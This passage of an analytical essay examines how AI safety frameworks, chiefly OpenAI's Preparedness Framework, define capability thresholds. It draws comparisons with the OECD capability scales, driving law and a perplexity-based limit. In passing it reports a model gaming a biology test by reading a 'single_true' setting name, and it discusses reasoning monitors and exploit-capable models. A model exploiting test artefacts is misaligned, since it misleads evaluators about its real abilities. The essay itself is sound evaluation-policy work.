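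OpenAI also changed how a model's rating affects its release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. thezvi calls this a retreat from earlier commitments but not a functional change, because the old rules already let safeguards lower a model's risk.

For the cyber threshold, by contrast, OpenAI rated its models without first changing the threshold. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to suit future models and the environments in which they operate. But two weeks later it judged Astra by the April 2025 version, and Terra's rating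 in October also referred to that version. OpenAI therefore missed its own timetable for the update.

The people who write the next version of the Preparedness Framework will know how Astra and Terra scored, so they will almost certainly see which models a new wording would let through. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations, which may help, but The Next Web reports that in July the company dissolved the preparedness team that had been responsible for the framework. The law constrains OpenAI's compliance document, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the Preparedness Framework free to define catastrophic risk differently and to keep changing.

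OpenAI could address much of the suspicion by rating Sol, Astra and Terra under both the old and new texts when it publishes the new one. If a rating changed, readers could see which words caused the change and ask for the reason.

### Whether flexible wording is a fault

Developers have a good argument for keeping their definitions somewhat loose. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify High capability in cybersecurity because its models had come close to the maximum score. A definition that named a score on either test would have gone out of date within months.

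Tests can also give misleading scores. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI retired, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Some versions of the model worked out that only one answer was correct because the name of a setting in the test's software included "single_true". A committee that had to follow the scores would have counted this as biological skill. OpenAI's committee can discount a flawed result, and it calls the framework a "living document" so that it can learn from such cases.

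*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for safeguards at High "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. The phrase "many hardened systems" is open to the same complaint. thezvi objects mainly that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI can name and measure in advance, and he regrets that it no longer covers persuasion or "unknown unknowns". More exact definitions would make the framework less vague but would not help with dangers that nobody has defined.

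The developers' argument is a better reason to be flexible about evidence than about the meanings of words. OpenAI can discard a broken test and still specify whether "many" means three systems or three hundred. If the meaning is left open, a committee can change its verdict by reinterpreting a word, and outsiders will not know whether the verdict changed because of the model or the interpretation.

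OpenAI interpreted the definition cautiously for Astra, which counts in its favour. The same wording would have allowed it to cite the failures on fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, rate the model High and avoid the stricter requirements. Terra's rating suggests that OpenAI kept to the broad reading, although the framework does not require the committee to follow its earlier decisions.

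## Level descriptions already written for machines

None of the frontier safety frameworks describes its threshold model, but level descriptions for machines have been written for other purposes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA school tests, has published levels for AI systems, and a group of AI researchers and psychologists has graded the tasks that such systems attempt. Lawmakers have come closest to a minimally competent candidate, since they judge whether a car may drive itself by comparing it with an imagined human driver.

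### The OECD's scales of human ability

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The nine scales, which include Language, Problem solving and Manipulation, each have five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The drafters wanted neighbouring levels to differ in kind, as Perie and colleagues advise for school descriptors. Many of the abilities have no formal test that both people and machines can take, so the experts also used competitions and studies of single systems, and relied on their own judgement where evidence was lacking.

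The Language scale covers several dimensions at once. Its OECD descriptors for levels 2 and 3 differ as follows:

| Dimension | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Produces grammatical language | Reliably interprets and produces correct meanings |
| Knowledge | From a single collection of texts | From several collections |
| Reasoning | Basic problem solving and analytics | Some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning |
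| Modes, such as text and speech | Two | Most |
| Languages | Those with the most data | A variety, even with modest data |
| Learning | May need a new design and retraining | Improves through fine-tuning |
| Typical task | Working out a sentence's grammar | Scoring essays, classifying texts |

Most of these rows separate the levels well, and the typical tasks help, but the reasoning row is unclear because "basic problem solving" and "some forms of problem solving" could describe the same system. A reader would need an example of a problem that a level 3 system usually solves and a level 2 system usually fails.

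That row mattered when the experts rated real systems. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably. The experts put large language models, such as GPT-4o, on the border between levels 2 and 3. These models had broad knowledge, handled many languages and improved with fine-tuning, but they reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn while in use. The experts settled on level 3 because the models had most of that level's other qualities.

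This decision depended heavily on matters outside the descriptor. In its chapter on method, the OECD says that when AI reaches a level, it can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although any single system may lack some of them. If the experts had required all aspects from the language models, the models' weak reasoning would have kept them at level 2. The experts also counted the models' inability to learn dynamically against them, but level 3 requires only improvement through fine-tuning, and continuous learning first appears at level 4. The experts seem to have added a requirement from outside the description, like the teachers who thought about the No Child Left Behind Act while setting cut scores.

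The shortened text can also mislead. The OECD's summary table lists "advanced" logical and social reasoning for level 3 systems, but the full descriptor attributes to them only "some forms of" it. Anyone who read only the summary would credit GPT-4o with advanced reasoning, although the commentary below the table describes its reasoning as a bottleneck. OpenAI's plain-language account of Critical made the opposite mistake, describing a weaker model than the definition did.

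Systems with very different abilities can share a level. On the Social interaction scale, GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both rated level 2. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but solves social problems less well. On the Problem solving scale, language models can handle problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the experts thought them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could solve. The overall rating of 2 came from older symbolic programs that plan logistics better than people do.

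The scales are also inconsistent about what is hard. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts, disappears at level 5 of the Knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of one's own knowledge is a level 3 skill on the Metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that it may need to harmonise the scales. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 4 on one scale may require an ability that is much rarer among people than level 4 on another.

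All the ratings are 2 or 3, partly because the drafters placed past achievements at the bottom of the scales and remaining problems at the top. The ratings describe systems as of November 2024. The OECD planned a first update for the start of 2026, and its team's call for evidence that year, Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, still referred to a beta version.

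The OECD wrote the scales to inform policymakers, and looser descriptions may be good enough for that. OECD (2026) has since used them to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI. A rating one level too high would distort such an estimate, but the same error in a safety framework would determine whether a company had to add safeguards. The OECD expects that many researchers may disagree with its ratings, and anyone writing a framework would need to know how often independent groups place the same system at different levels.

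### Rubrics that grade the task

Another way to describe a level is to grade tasks and then find out which ones a system can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for grading tasks. Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains, which make it harder without calling for more skill.

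Each rubric opens with a general description of the demand, then describes levels from 0, where the task doesn't need the ability at all, to "5+", which has no upper limit. Each level has three example tasks. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle that relates A to E through a chain of statements, such as "all A are B" and "some B are C", may be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

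The examples serve much the same purpose as the tasks in the draft grade 4 descriptor. A rater who isn't sure what level 4 means can check whether a new question is more like Sally's marble or the examples one level down.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. They compared its ratings with people's and treated the agreement as evidence that the rubrics are clear. The agreement is good evidence that different readers understand the words and examples the same way, something the Canadian physicians did not achieve in their first round. But raters can agree that a question is level 4 even if it is easy for the systems that answer it, so agreement alone can't show that the levels measure difficulty.

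To test this, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted how each model's success changed as the demand rose, which gave it an ability score on every scale. They then trained a simple predictor that uses a question's demand levels to estimate whether a given model will answer correctly. It did better than predictors that used numerical summaries of the question's text and predictors made by fine-tuning a language model, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. An average score can't predict success on individual questions. DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics questions doesn't separate the easy questions it will get right from the hard ones it may miss.

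In one illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile predicts failure because the question demands a 4 on the second scale, where the system has only a 2. A single overall score would suggest success, since the system's abilities total 9 and the question's demands total 5. This method resolves the earlier algebra and geometry problem by assuming that strength on one scale doesn't make up for weakness on another. A drafter who used these scales to describe a threshold model would have to decide whether that is also true of the danger in question.

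The rubric for the amount of material guards against a common way to make a test look harder, which is to combine many easy tasks into one question. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.95^10), although no single addition has become harder. A separate measure records how easily a system could guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice tests. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks had too few easy or hard questions on the skill they were said to measure, or required other skills as well.

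The method has limits that matter for safety frameworks. The ratings cover questions with markable answers, and Zhou and colleagues leave interactive, real-world assessment for later work, so a profile can't measure uplift. Somebody also has to choose the success rate that counts as having an ability, as the organisers of a Bookmark panel do.

### The careful and competent driver

The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless and dangerous driving in British criminal law by comparison with an imagined competent and careful driver. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of that driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that and the danger would be obvious to them. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to machines, requiring the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent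 human drivers, and that roads become safer than they would be without them.

A court can decide after a crash whether a driver was careless, but an engineer needs to know in advance which crashes the vehicle must avoid, and the words alone don't specify a braking distance. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, gives a figure for each stage of the driver's response to danger. When a slower car in the next lane starts to move across, the regulation's model driver notices a risk once that car has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared) over 0.6 seconds.

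These values determine which collisions count as preventable. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the model driver covers 11.5 metres of it before she brakes, 5.5 metres while the brakes build up and 3.9 metres at full braking, or about 21 metres in all. If the other car starts to cut in 22 metres ahead, she avoids it, so an automated system must avoid it too. A driver who took 1 second to start braking instead of 0.75 would need 23.5 metres and would crash. With that driver as the model, the law would not require the system to avoid this collision. People who think the requirement is too strict or too lenient can argue about the 0.75-second figure.

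Drafters and researchers have disputed the model's behaviour as well as its figures. The original model does not brake until the risk is clear, and then brakes hard, while a careful person might ease off as soon as a car began to drift towards her. A 2022 amendment, which extended the regulation to motorway speeds of up to 130 km/h, added a second model that brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows. Neither model steers out of the way. Both were meant to represent the same careful and competent person, but in some situations one avoids a collision that the other doesn't.

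Another dispute was over which human driver to use as the standard. In a review of the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in 2020 whether a self-driving vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. They left the choice to ministers. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a vehicle could be safer than average and still hit a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen. But a comparison with the average is easier to check, because insurers and police count crashes, while nobody has crash statistics for competent and careful drivers as a group.

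The 2024 Act keeps both ideas, requiring automated vehicles to meet the standard of a human driver and to improve road safety overall. Under the first requirement, a particular failure can be inexcusable even if the totals look good. The second helps identify problems that no comparison of single crashes would reveal.

This translation was possible because millions of people drive, so engineers can measure reaction times and braking, and because the regulation covers a narrow situation with few variables. A definition such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" has neither advantage. The regulation is still a useful precedent for the order of work, because its drafters first named a person and then stated how she behaves under given conditions.

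### A number without a description

OpenAI has proposed the opposite approach, a limit set at a point on a scale before anyone can describe what that point means. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

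Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. If the model gives the true token x_t a probability p(x_t) based on everything before it, the average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ_t ln p(x_t)

and the perplexity is e^L. Pachocki reports L, which he calls log-perplexity, and lower is better. Since e^(−L) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token, his figures translate as follows, assuming natural logarithms:

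| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown, but he expects transformative abilities |

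Except for the future models, the last column works like a set of reporting descriptors. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores, and he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range.

The measure has advantages over the tests behind the Astra verdicts. It applies to the base model, before training teaches it to refuse requests, so refusals can't hide much of what the model can do. Developers can compute it before they know which dangers to test for, and it doesn't reach a maximum within months as OpenAI's hacking tests did. Pachocki points out that benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, while perplexity has remained informative.

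He also lists four weaknesses. The scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any task people care about, they don't reflect progress made outside the initial training, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The comparison problem comes partly from the choice of text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and Infocom, relaying a TechCrunch report, notes that outsiders can't verify them. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average three. If the first scores 0.82 per token, the second will score about 0.61, because each of its tokens contains less to predict. The second model would appear to have passed the range that worries Pachocki without being any better than the first.

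Companies can solve this if they cooperate. Microsoft, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI, tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces Microsoft's suggestion that companies report the loss per byte instead, which removes the effect of the tokens. Companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

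The omission of later training is more serious for a threshold. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from training after the initial stage, especially the training that produced reasoning models. Pachocki agrees that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without improving its perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's score, GPT-5.2 might have stayed within the limit. Zhou and colleagues' profiles did show this kind of change, since models trained to reason at length scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning.

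It is also uncertain how much perplexity itself explains. The model that reached about 0.76 produced striking mathematics, but thezvi points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so two improvements that arrive together needn't be cause and effect. The minimum possible perplexity is also unknown, and Pachocki expects that as models approach it, their scores will change more slowly while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in ability. A limit set 0.02 too low could then let through a far stronger model than intended, and the error would not be apparent from the score.

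Other parts of the proposal still depend on descriptions. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A company could meet that condition with a monitor that catches half of serious misbehaviour or one that misses one case in a thousand. The developers would have to describe the weakest acceptable monitor, which they can't do with a perplexity score.

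## Rewriting a framework definition as a description of the threshold model

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is a good definition to rewrite because it already compares the model's help to that of an imagined person, a mid-career engineer. Research managers have worked with such engineers and can describe one who is barely good enough, as nursing supervisors can with newly licensed nurses. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, so the wording can still change. The descriptions below, including their numbers, are illustrations that OpenAI has neither written nor approved.

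### The decision behind the threshold

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend that designers of safety tests start with the decision the test will inform, then work out the threats relevant to that decision, the capabilities those threats require and the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about insiders, who already know the network, so testers can ignore the system's skill at scouting a target from outside.

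A High rating in self-improvement would add no new controls for Astra. The only specific safeguard OpenAI attaches to this level is a set of security controls that it also requires at High in biology and cybersecurity, and Astra already has to meet them because of its ratings in those categories.

The rating would add a warning. OpenAI describes this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it would need at Critical. A late warning leaves less time for this work, while a false alarm means the company starts it early. Drafters should therefore place doubtful models above the threshold.

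The purpose also determines whose use of the model matters. In self-improvement, OpenAI's own researchers, not attackers, get the most out of the model, so drafters should imagine a staff member with the company's best internal tools.

OpenAI's sentence can stay as the policy descriptor, but the threshold descriptor has to describe the weakest engineer whom research managers would still call "highly performant". Describing the weakest tolerable mid-career engineer instead would lower the threshold while appearing only to clarify it.

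### Six choices that the original leaves open

| Dimension | What the original leaves open | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | What work the assistant does | Tasks that take a mid-career engineer about eight hours |
| Success rate | How often the work has to be right | Two out of three, counting only the result that the researcher receives |
| Human help | How much the researcher may steer | A written request, and up to half an hour for questions and checking |
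| Breadth | How many researchers have to benefit | At least four of five kinds of research engineering |
| Tools and budget | What equipment the model has | The best tools and largest computing allowance that researchers routinely get |
| Baseline year | What "2024" means as staff change | The time an engineer needs with only the tools of 2024 |

Day-long tasks suit the purpose because OpenAI has records of work on this scale, including the bugs on which the debugging test in its Astra system card is based.

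The success rate means little unless the drafters also fix the number of attempts. If a model succeeds on one attempt in three, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. On some of its hacking tests, OpenAI counts a model's best result from four or five attempts. This suits an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. A researcher who has to check which of three answers is correct loses the time that an assistant should save her, so the draft counts only the result she receives.

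The Astra card also suggests using a list to describe breadth. Its five self-improvement tests cover debugging experiments, speeding up low-level code, improving a small training run, improving a model after its initial training, and solving general machine-learning problems. Requiring four of the five allows for one weak area, which most human engineers have.

If the baseline is attached to tasks instead of people, it doesn't matter that new researchers have no 2024 baseline at the company. OpenAI could look up how long old tasks took, but the solutions may be in the model's training data, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a model trained on a task may reproduce the answer from memory. It would be safer to write new tasks and pay engineers to do a sample of them with 2024 tools.

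### The models on either side of the line

*Illustrative draft: the weakest model at High.* In at least four of the five kinds of work, the model completes two out of three day-long tasks from a written request, and each task takes no more than half an hour of the researcher's time. It usually fails when:

- the task would take an engineer a week;
- the request rests on a mistaken assumption that an experienced engineer would question;
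- the job is to choose the next experiment, not to carry it out;
- the job is to plan a full-scale training run.

In this illustrative draft, the strongest model still below High completes, in all five kinds of work, two out of three jobs that would take an engineer half an hour. It completes only about half of the day-long tasks, and the researcher has to step in several times during each.

The last item in the list of failures is based on a caution in the Astra card. Astra did better than its predecessor at improving a small training run on a single processor, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show that Astra can design and run training at the largest scale.

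The description of the model below the threshold is harder to write, because drafters tend to think about the danger itself. OpenAI's framework has no such description because OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in 2025. thezvi, objecting to another change in the same revision, argued that a company needs to track risks long before they become problems. A description of the strongest model below High would help testers do this by showing what to expect just before the threshold. Gekker and colleagues likewise advise testing at the critical level and within a margin around it.

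A model that completes 58% of the day-long tasks falls between the two descriptions. Because the threshold is a warning, assessors should treat such a model as High.

The gap between the two descriptions also determines how many tasks the testers need. If they used 41 tasks, as in OpenAI's debugging test, and set the pass mark halfway between success rates of one in two and two in three, they would put a model with either rate on the wrong side of the mark roughly one time in seven. With about 90 tasks, the error falls to about one in twenty. Testing all five kinds of work this thoroughly would take about 450 day-long tasks. Timing every task would take engineers about 3,600 hours, or two years of one person's work, so OpenAI would probably time only a sample.

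### Necessary, sufficient and indicative clauses

A necessary clause describes a capability that every model at High has, so a model without it is below High. A sufficient clause describes a capability that puts a model at High regardless of its other capabilities. An indicative clause makes a High rating more or less likely but doesn't settle it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes industry tests that use similar reasoning. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether a model has a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. If the model lacks the skill, the bottleneck remains and the testers can conclude that the risk is low. If it has the skill, the developer adds safeguards as a precaution or tests further. So the skill works like a necessary clause. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of a realistic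 attack with and without the model. A large gain with the model is much closer to a sufficient clause, because the finding doesn't depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck. The Forum's relative assessments, which compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of earlier models, mostly supply indicative evidence.

It is tempting to mark the day-long tasks as necessary, since they are the centre of the draft. But OpenAI's sentence is about impact, and a model could have the same impact in another way. A researcher's weekly gain from an assistant is roughly

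W = n(ph − c)

where n is the number of tasks she hands over in a week, p is the share of the results that she can use, h is the number of hours an engineer would need for each task, and c is the number of hours she spends on instructions and checking. The formula treats an hour of her time as worth an hour of the engineer's.

Suppose that a human assistant does five eight-hour tasks a week, that 90% of the results are usable, and that each task takes an hour of the researcher's time. The researcher gains 5 × (0.9 × 8 − 1) = 31 hours a week. With the weakest model at High, she gains (2/3 × 8) − 0.5, or about 4.8 hours, per task, so she would have to delegate six or seven tasks a week to gain as much.

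Another model might make only 45-minute repairs but get 90% of them right and need six minutes of her attention for each. It would save her 0.575 hours per repair and match the engineer with about 54 repairs a week. This model also belongs at High, although it may never finish a day-long task. Either completing the day-long tasks or showing the measured gain is therefore enough to place a model at High.

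The formula can also be used to check the description of the model below the line. If each of that model's half-hour jobs took six minutes of the researcher's attention, she would need to hand over about 133 a week to gain 31 hours. Few researchers have that many, so the model's skill at short jobs wouldn't put it at High.

| OpenAI's wording | Illustrative clause | Status | Observation that would settle it |
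|---|---|---|---|
| "every OpenAI researcher" | Completes two out of three half-hour jobs in at least four of the five kinds of work | Necessary | Outside engineers mark results on about 90 new jobs of each kind, without knowing what produced them |
| "2024 baseline" | Completes these jobs more often than the best tools of 2024 | Necessary | Testers run those tools on the same jobs |
| "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Completes two out of three day-long tasks in at least four kinds of work, with up to half an hour of the researcher's time on each | Sufficient | The same marking on day-long tasks, with a log of the researcher's time |
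| "impact is equivalent" | Saves researchers in at least four kinds of work as many hours a week as a human assistant would | Sufficient | A trial of several weeks in which OpenAI gives researchers, at random, either the model or an engineer |
| No counterpart | Solves nearly all of a set of known research bugs | Indicative | OpenAI's test of 41 bugs, of which Astra solved 32 |
| No counterpart | Fails most week-long tasks and seldom questions a mistaken request | Indicative | A small set of such tasks, on which regular success would suggest a model well above the line |

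The bug test is only indicative, because it covers just one of the five kinds of work. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider gains in research ability, so a good score is a reason to run the longer tests.

The clause on day-long tasks involves a policy choice. A model could meet it at a company whose researchers have few such tasks to hand over, so its actual impact would be smaller than the original sentence requires. The draft still counts meeting the clause as sufficient, because waiting for the impact would delay the warning. This choice also makes the rating depend less on how much computing power the company has that year.

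These labels let the drafters check the draft's logic, because any model that meets a sufficient clause must also meet every necessary one. If a trial found that a model saved researchers as much time as an engineer does but failed the half-hour jobs, the necessary clause would be wrong and the drafters would have to remove or lower it.

### Testing the draft on past models

The next step is to check whether independent readers place the threshold at the same point. The organisers could recruit about a dozen research engineers with no financial interest in OpenAI and give them only the draft. Outside judges matter particularly for self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the Critical level, points out that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. In the Astra card, two outside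 organisations, SecureBio and Irregular, report on biology and cybersecurity, while the self-improvement results come from OpenAI's own suite.

The engineers would sort profiles of past models, each showing success rates by kind and length of task, the researcher's time, and some samples of work. The organisers could make 30 profiles by testing ten models with three sets of tools each. They should remove names, dates and OpenAI's ratings, and choose mostly models near the threshold, since any wording would distinguish a 2022 chatbot from Astra. They should also check that every task was possible. OpenAI stopped using one of its older self-improvement tests partly because some problems were unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret.

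Each engineer first works alone and places every profile below the line, at it (between the two descriptions) or above it. Suppose two of them, Ana and Ben, sort the 30 profiles like this:

| | Ben: below | Ben: at | Ben: above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: below | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Ana: at | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Ana: above | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 12 | 30 |

They agree on 7 + 4 + 8 = 19 profiles, or 63%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Given how often each of them uses each category, the expected share is (12 × 8 + 8 × 10 + 10 × 12)/30² = 33%. Cohen's kappa, a two-judge counterpart of the Fleiss' kappa in the Canadian study of Ebel's method, removes the chance element:

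κ = (0.63 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.45

The draft is therefore only moderately clear to them. Their disagreements also show which parts of it to fix. If the four profiles that Ana placed below the line and Ben placed at it all describe models that needed frequent correction, the clause on human help needs rewriting.

Ana and Ben then explain their reasons to each other and sort the profiles again. Suppose they now agree on 27 of the 30, with chance agreement at 34%. Kappa rises to (0.90 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.85. As with the Canadian physicians, convergence alone doesn't show a shared reading, so the organisers should give the engineers a second batch of profiles that they haven't discussed. If kappa falls back to 0.5, the discussion settled the first 30 profiles but did little to produce a shared reading.

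Once the text passes this test, OpenAI should finalize and date it before evaluating its next model. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about thresholds while designing an evaluation, because disputes during the final assessment do far more damage. If the next model exposes a flaw in the wording, the company can rate that model under the existing text, then revise the wording. Unlike a revision of the text, replacing a worn-out test changes only the evidence for a clause.

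OpenAI could publish a self-improvement descriptor in full, since an attacker would learn very little from day-long engineering tasks. A biological descriptor would be harder to publish. OpenAI keeps the detailed scenarios behind its biological safeguards private because they could help someone build a weapon, but it has shown them to selected outside parties. A similar outside party could hold the fixed text of a biological descriptor and later confirm that it hadn't changed.

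The company could then use the sorted models as reference points. If a new model does worse on every relevant test than one the panel placed below the line, the company can clear the new model quickly, as in the Forum's relative assessments. But the company would have to retest the older models from time to time, since better tools may have put some of them over the line.

### Expert panels and proposals that come close

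Some AI developers and researchers already use parts of this procedure. OpenAI set thresholds for two biology tests, both now retired, after surveying 20 independent experts and consulting its own specialists. The thresholds were a score of 30% on identifying which proteins would bind to a target and a 90% win rate against a freely available program for designing DNA sequences. OpenAI also brought together 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists for two days to discuss what holds back an expert trying to create a new pathogen, and which tests would show that a model had removed the obstacle.

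The Astra card reports no description of a borderline model that would connect the survey's numbers to the workshop's content.

Gekker and colleagues come closer to proposing a shared picture of the threshold. They say a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. They accept a verbal threshold such as "high-school level" if an expert can tell what it means. They base these guidelines on practice and leave experimental validation to future work. The sorting exercise would be one way to test whether a threshold is easy to resolve.

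*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests that outside experts grade a developer's framework from A to F on seven criteria. One of its three methods is a Delphi study, in which the experts grade the framework, meet to explain their grades, and may then change them. They grade a whole policy rather than a model, but the paper acknowledges the familiar problem that graders may find it difficult to tell the six grades apart.

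The critique of OpenAI's red line would replace the verbal definition of Critical self-improvement with a measurement. An independent body would call a halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by the research organisation METR, passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The company would no longer decide whether the threshold had been crossed, and there would be much less to interpret. But the measurement specifies only the difficulty of the tasks and the success rate, not how many kinds of research the tasks must cover or what a model at the limit would still need people for, so nobody could use it to judge whether two months was too late or too early.

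### Two threshold models at Critical cyber

The "or" in OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity yields two threshold models, one for each condition. The drafts below deal only with the wording.

This illustrative draft describes the exploit model. Given source code, standard research tools and a computing budget set in advance, the model finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits for at least 10 of 40 up-to-date products. Outside experts choose the 40 beforehand, and at least three of the ten products must help run essential services such as power or payments. At least one exploit must give full control of a system. People may correct faults in the test set-up but may not comment on the model's work. The model may still be unable to plan an attack on a whole organisation.

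In this illustrative draft, the attack model receives a goal of one or two sentences, then plans and completes an attack in a simulated network with up-to-date defences. It succeeds in at least a third of its attempts, and reviewers find no published account of the method it used. It may be unable to find any previously unknown flaw.

The limitation at the end of each draft distinguishes the two models. The attack model can qualify without finding flaws because OpenAI's examples of novel operations include new methods of controlling compromised machines as well as new flaws. A panel that saw only the original sentence might picture a single model that does everything it describes, which would be much stronger than either of the two.

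The draft replaces "many" with a count of products and the size of the list they come from. Outside experts choose the list beforehand because breaking into ten products that the testers had picked for looking vulnerable would prove much less. The count also affects the rating, because if it were two, the browser and operating system that Astra broke into under expert supervision would be enough for that part of the definition, whereas if it were ten, OpenAI would have to rely on other evidence, such as Irregular's tests.

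The phrase "several months" in the Critical level for self-improvement has the same problem. The critique of the red line estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate at five times the normal speed before the definition applied, which implies a wait of a little over seven months. If "several" meant three, only 15 months of progress would accumulate.

### Why danger needs only one route

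A minimally competent doctor must have all the essential skills, so a candidate who can diagnose but can't recognise an emergency should be refused a licence, however good her diagnoses are. A model needs only one workable route to severe harm to cross a danger threshold, so a model that can build exploits for many hardened systems isn't safe just because it can't plan a whole attack.

Within each route, a model must meet every requirement, as in a licensing examination. A model that finds flaws but can't turn them into working exploits hasn't completed the exploit route, just as a doctor who lacks an essential skill hasn't qualified. The "or" applies only between routes. A panel would make a serious mistake by adding up scores across the two cyber conditions, because a low score on one could offset a dangerous score on the other.

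Clearing a model also resembles licensing. To show that a model is below Critical, assessors have to show that it falls short on every route, much as a board has to be satisfied about every essential before it passes a candidate. Each item added to either list adds another chance of error. Suppose a board tests five essentials separately, and each test wrongly fails a competent candidate 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, she has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of failing at least one. A developer that tests five routes under the same assumptions would wrongly flag a harmless model equally often. Boards can let candidates retake a paper, and OpenAI's framework similarly lets its committee order a deeper investigation before reaching a decision.

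This difference matters most when people with experience of professional examinations draft the clauses. Adding a requirement to a licence makes it harder to get and normally protects the public better, but adding one to a route makes the threshold harder to reach, so the safeguards apply to fewer models. If a drafter added to the attack model's description a requirement to stay undetected for a month, the text would look more thorough, but a model that could shut down a payment system in an afternoon and not stay hidden that long would no longer meet it.

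## Where a threshold model differs from a borderline candidate

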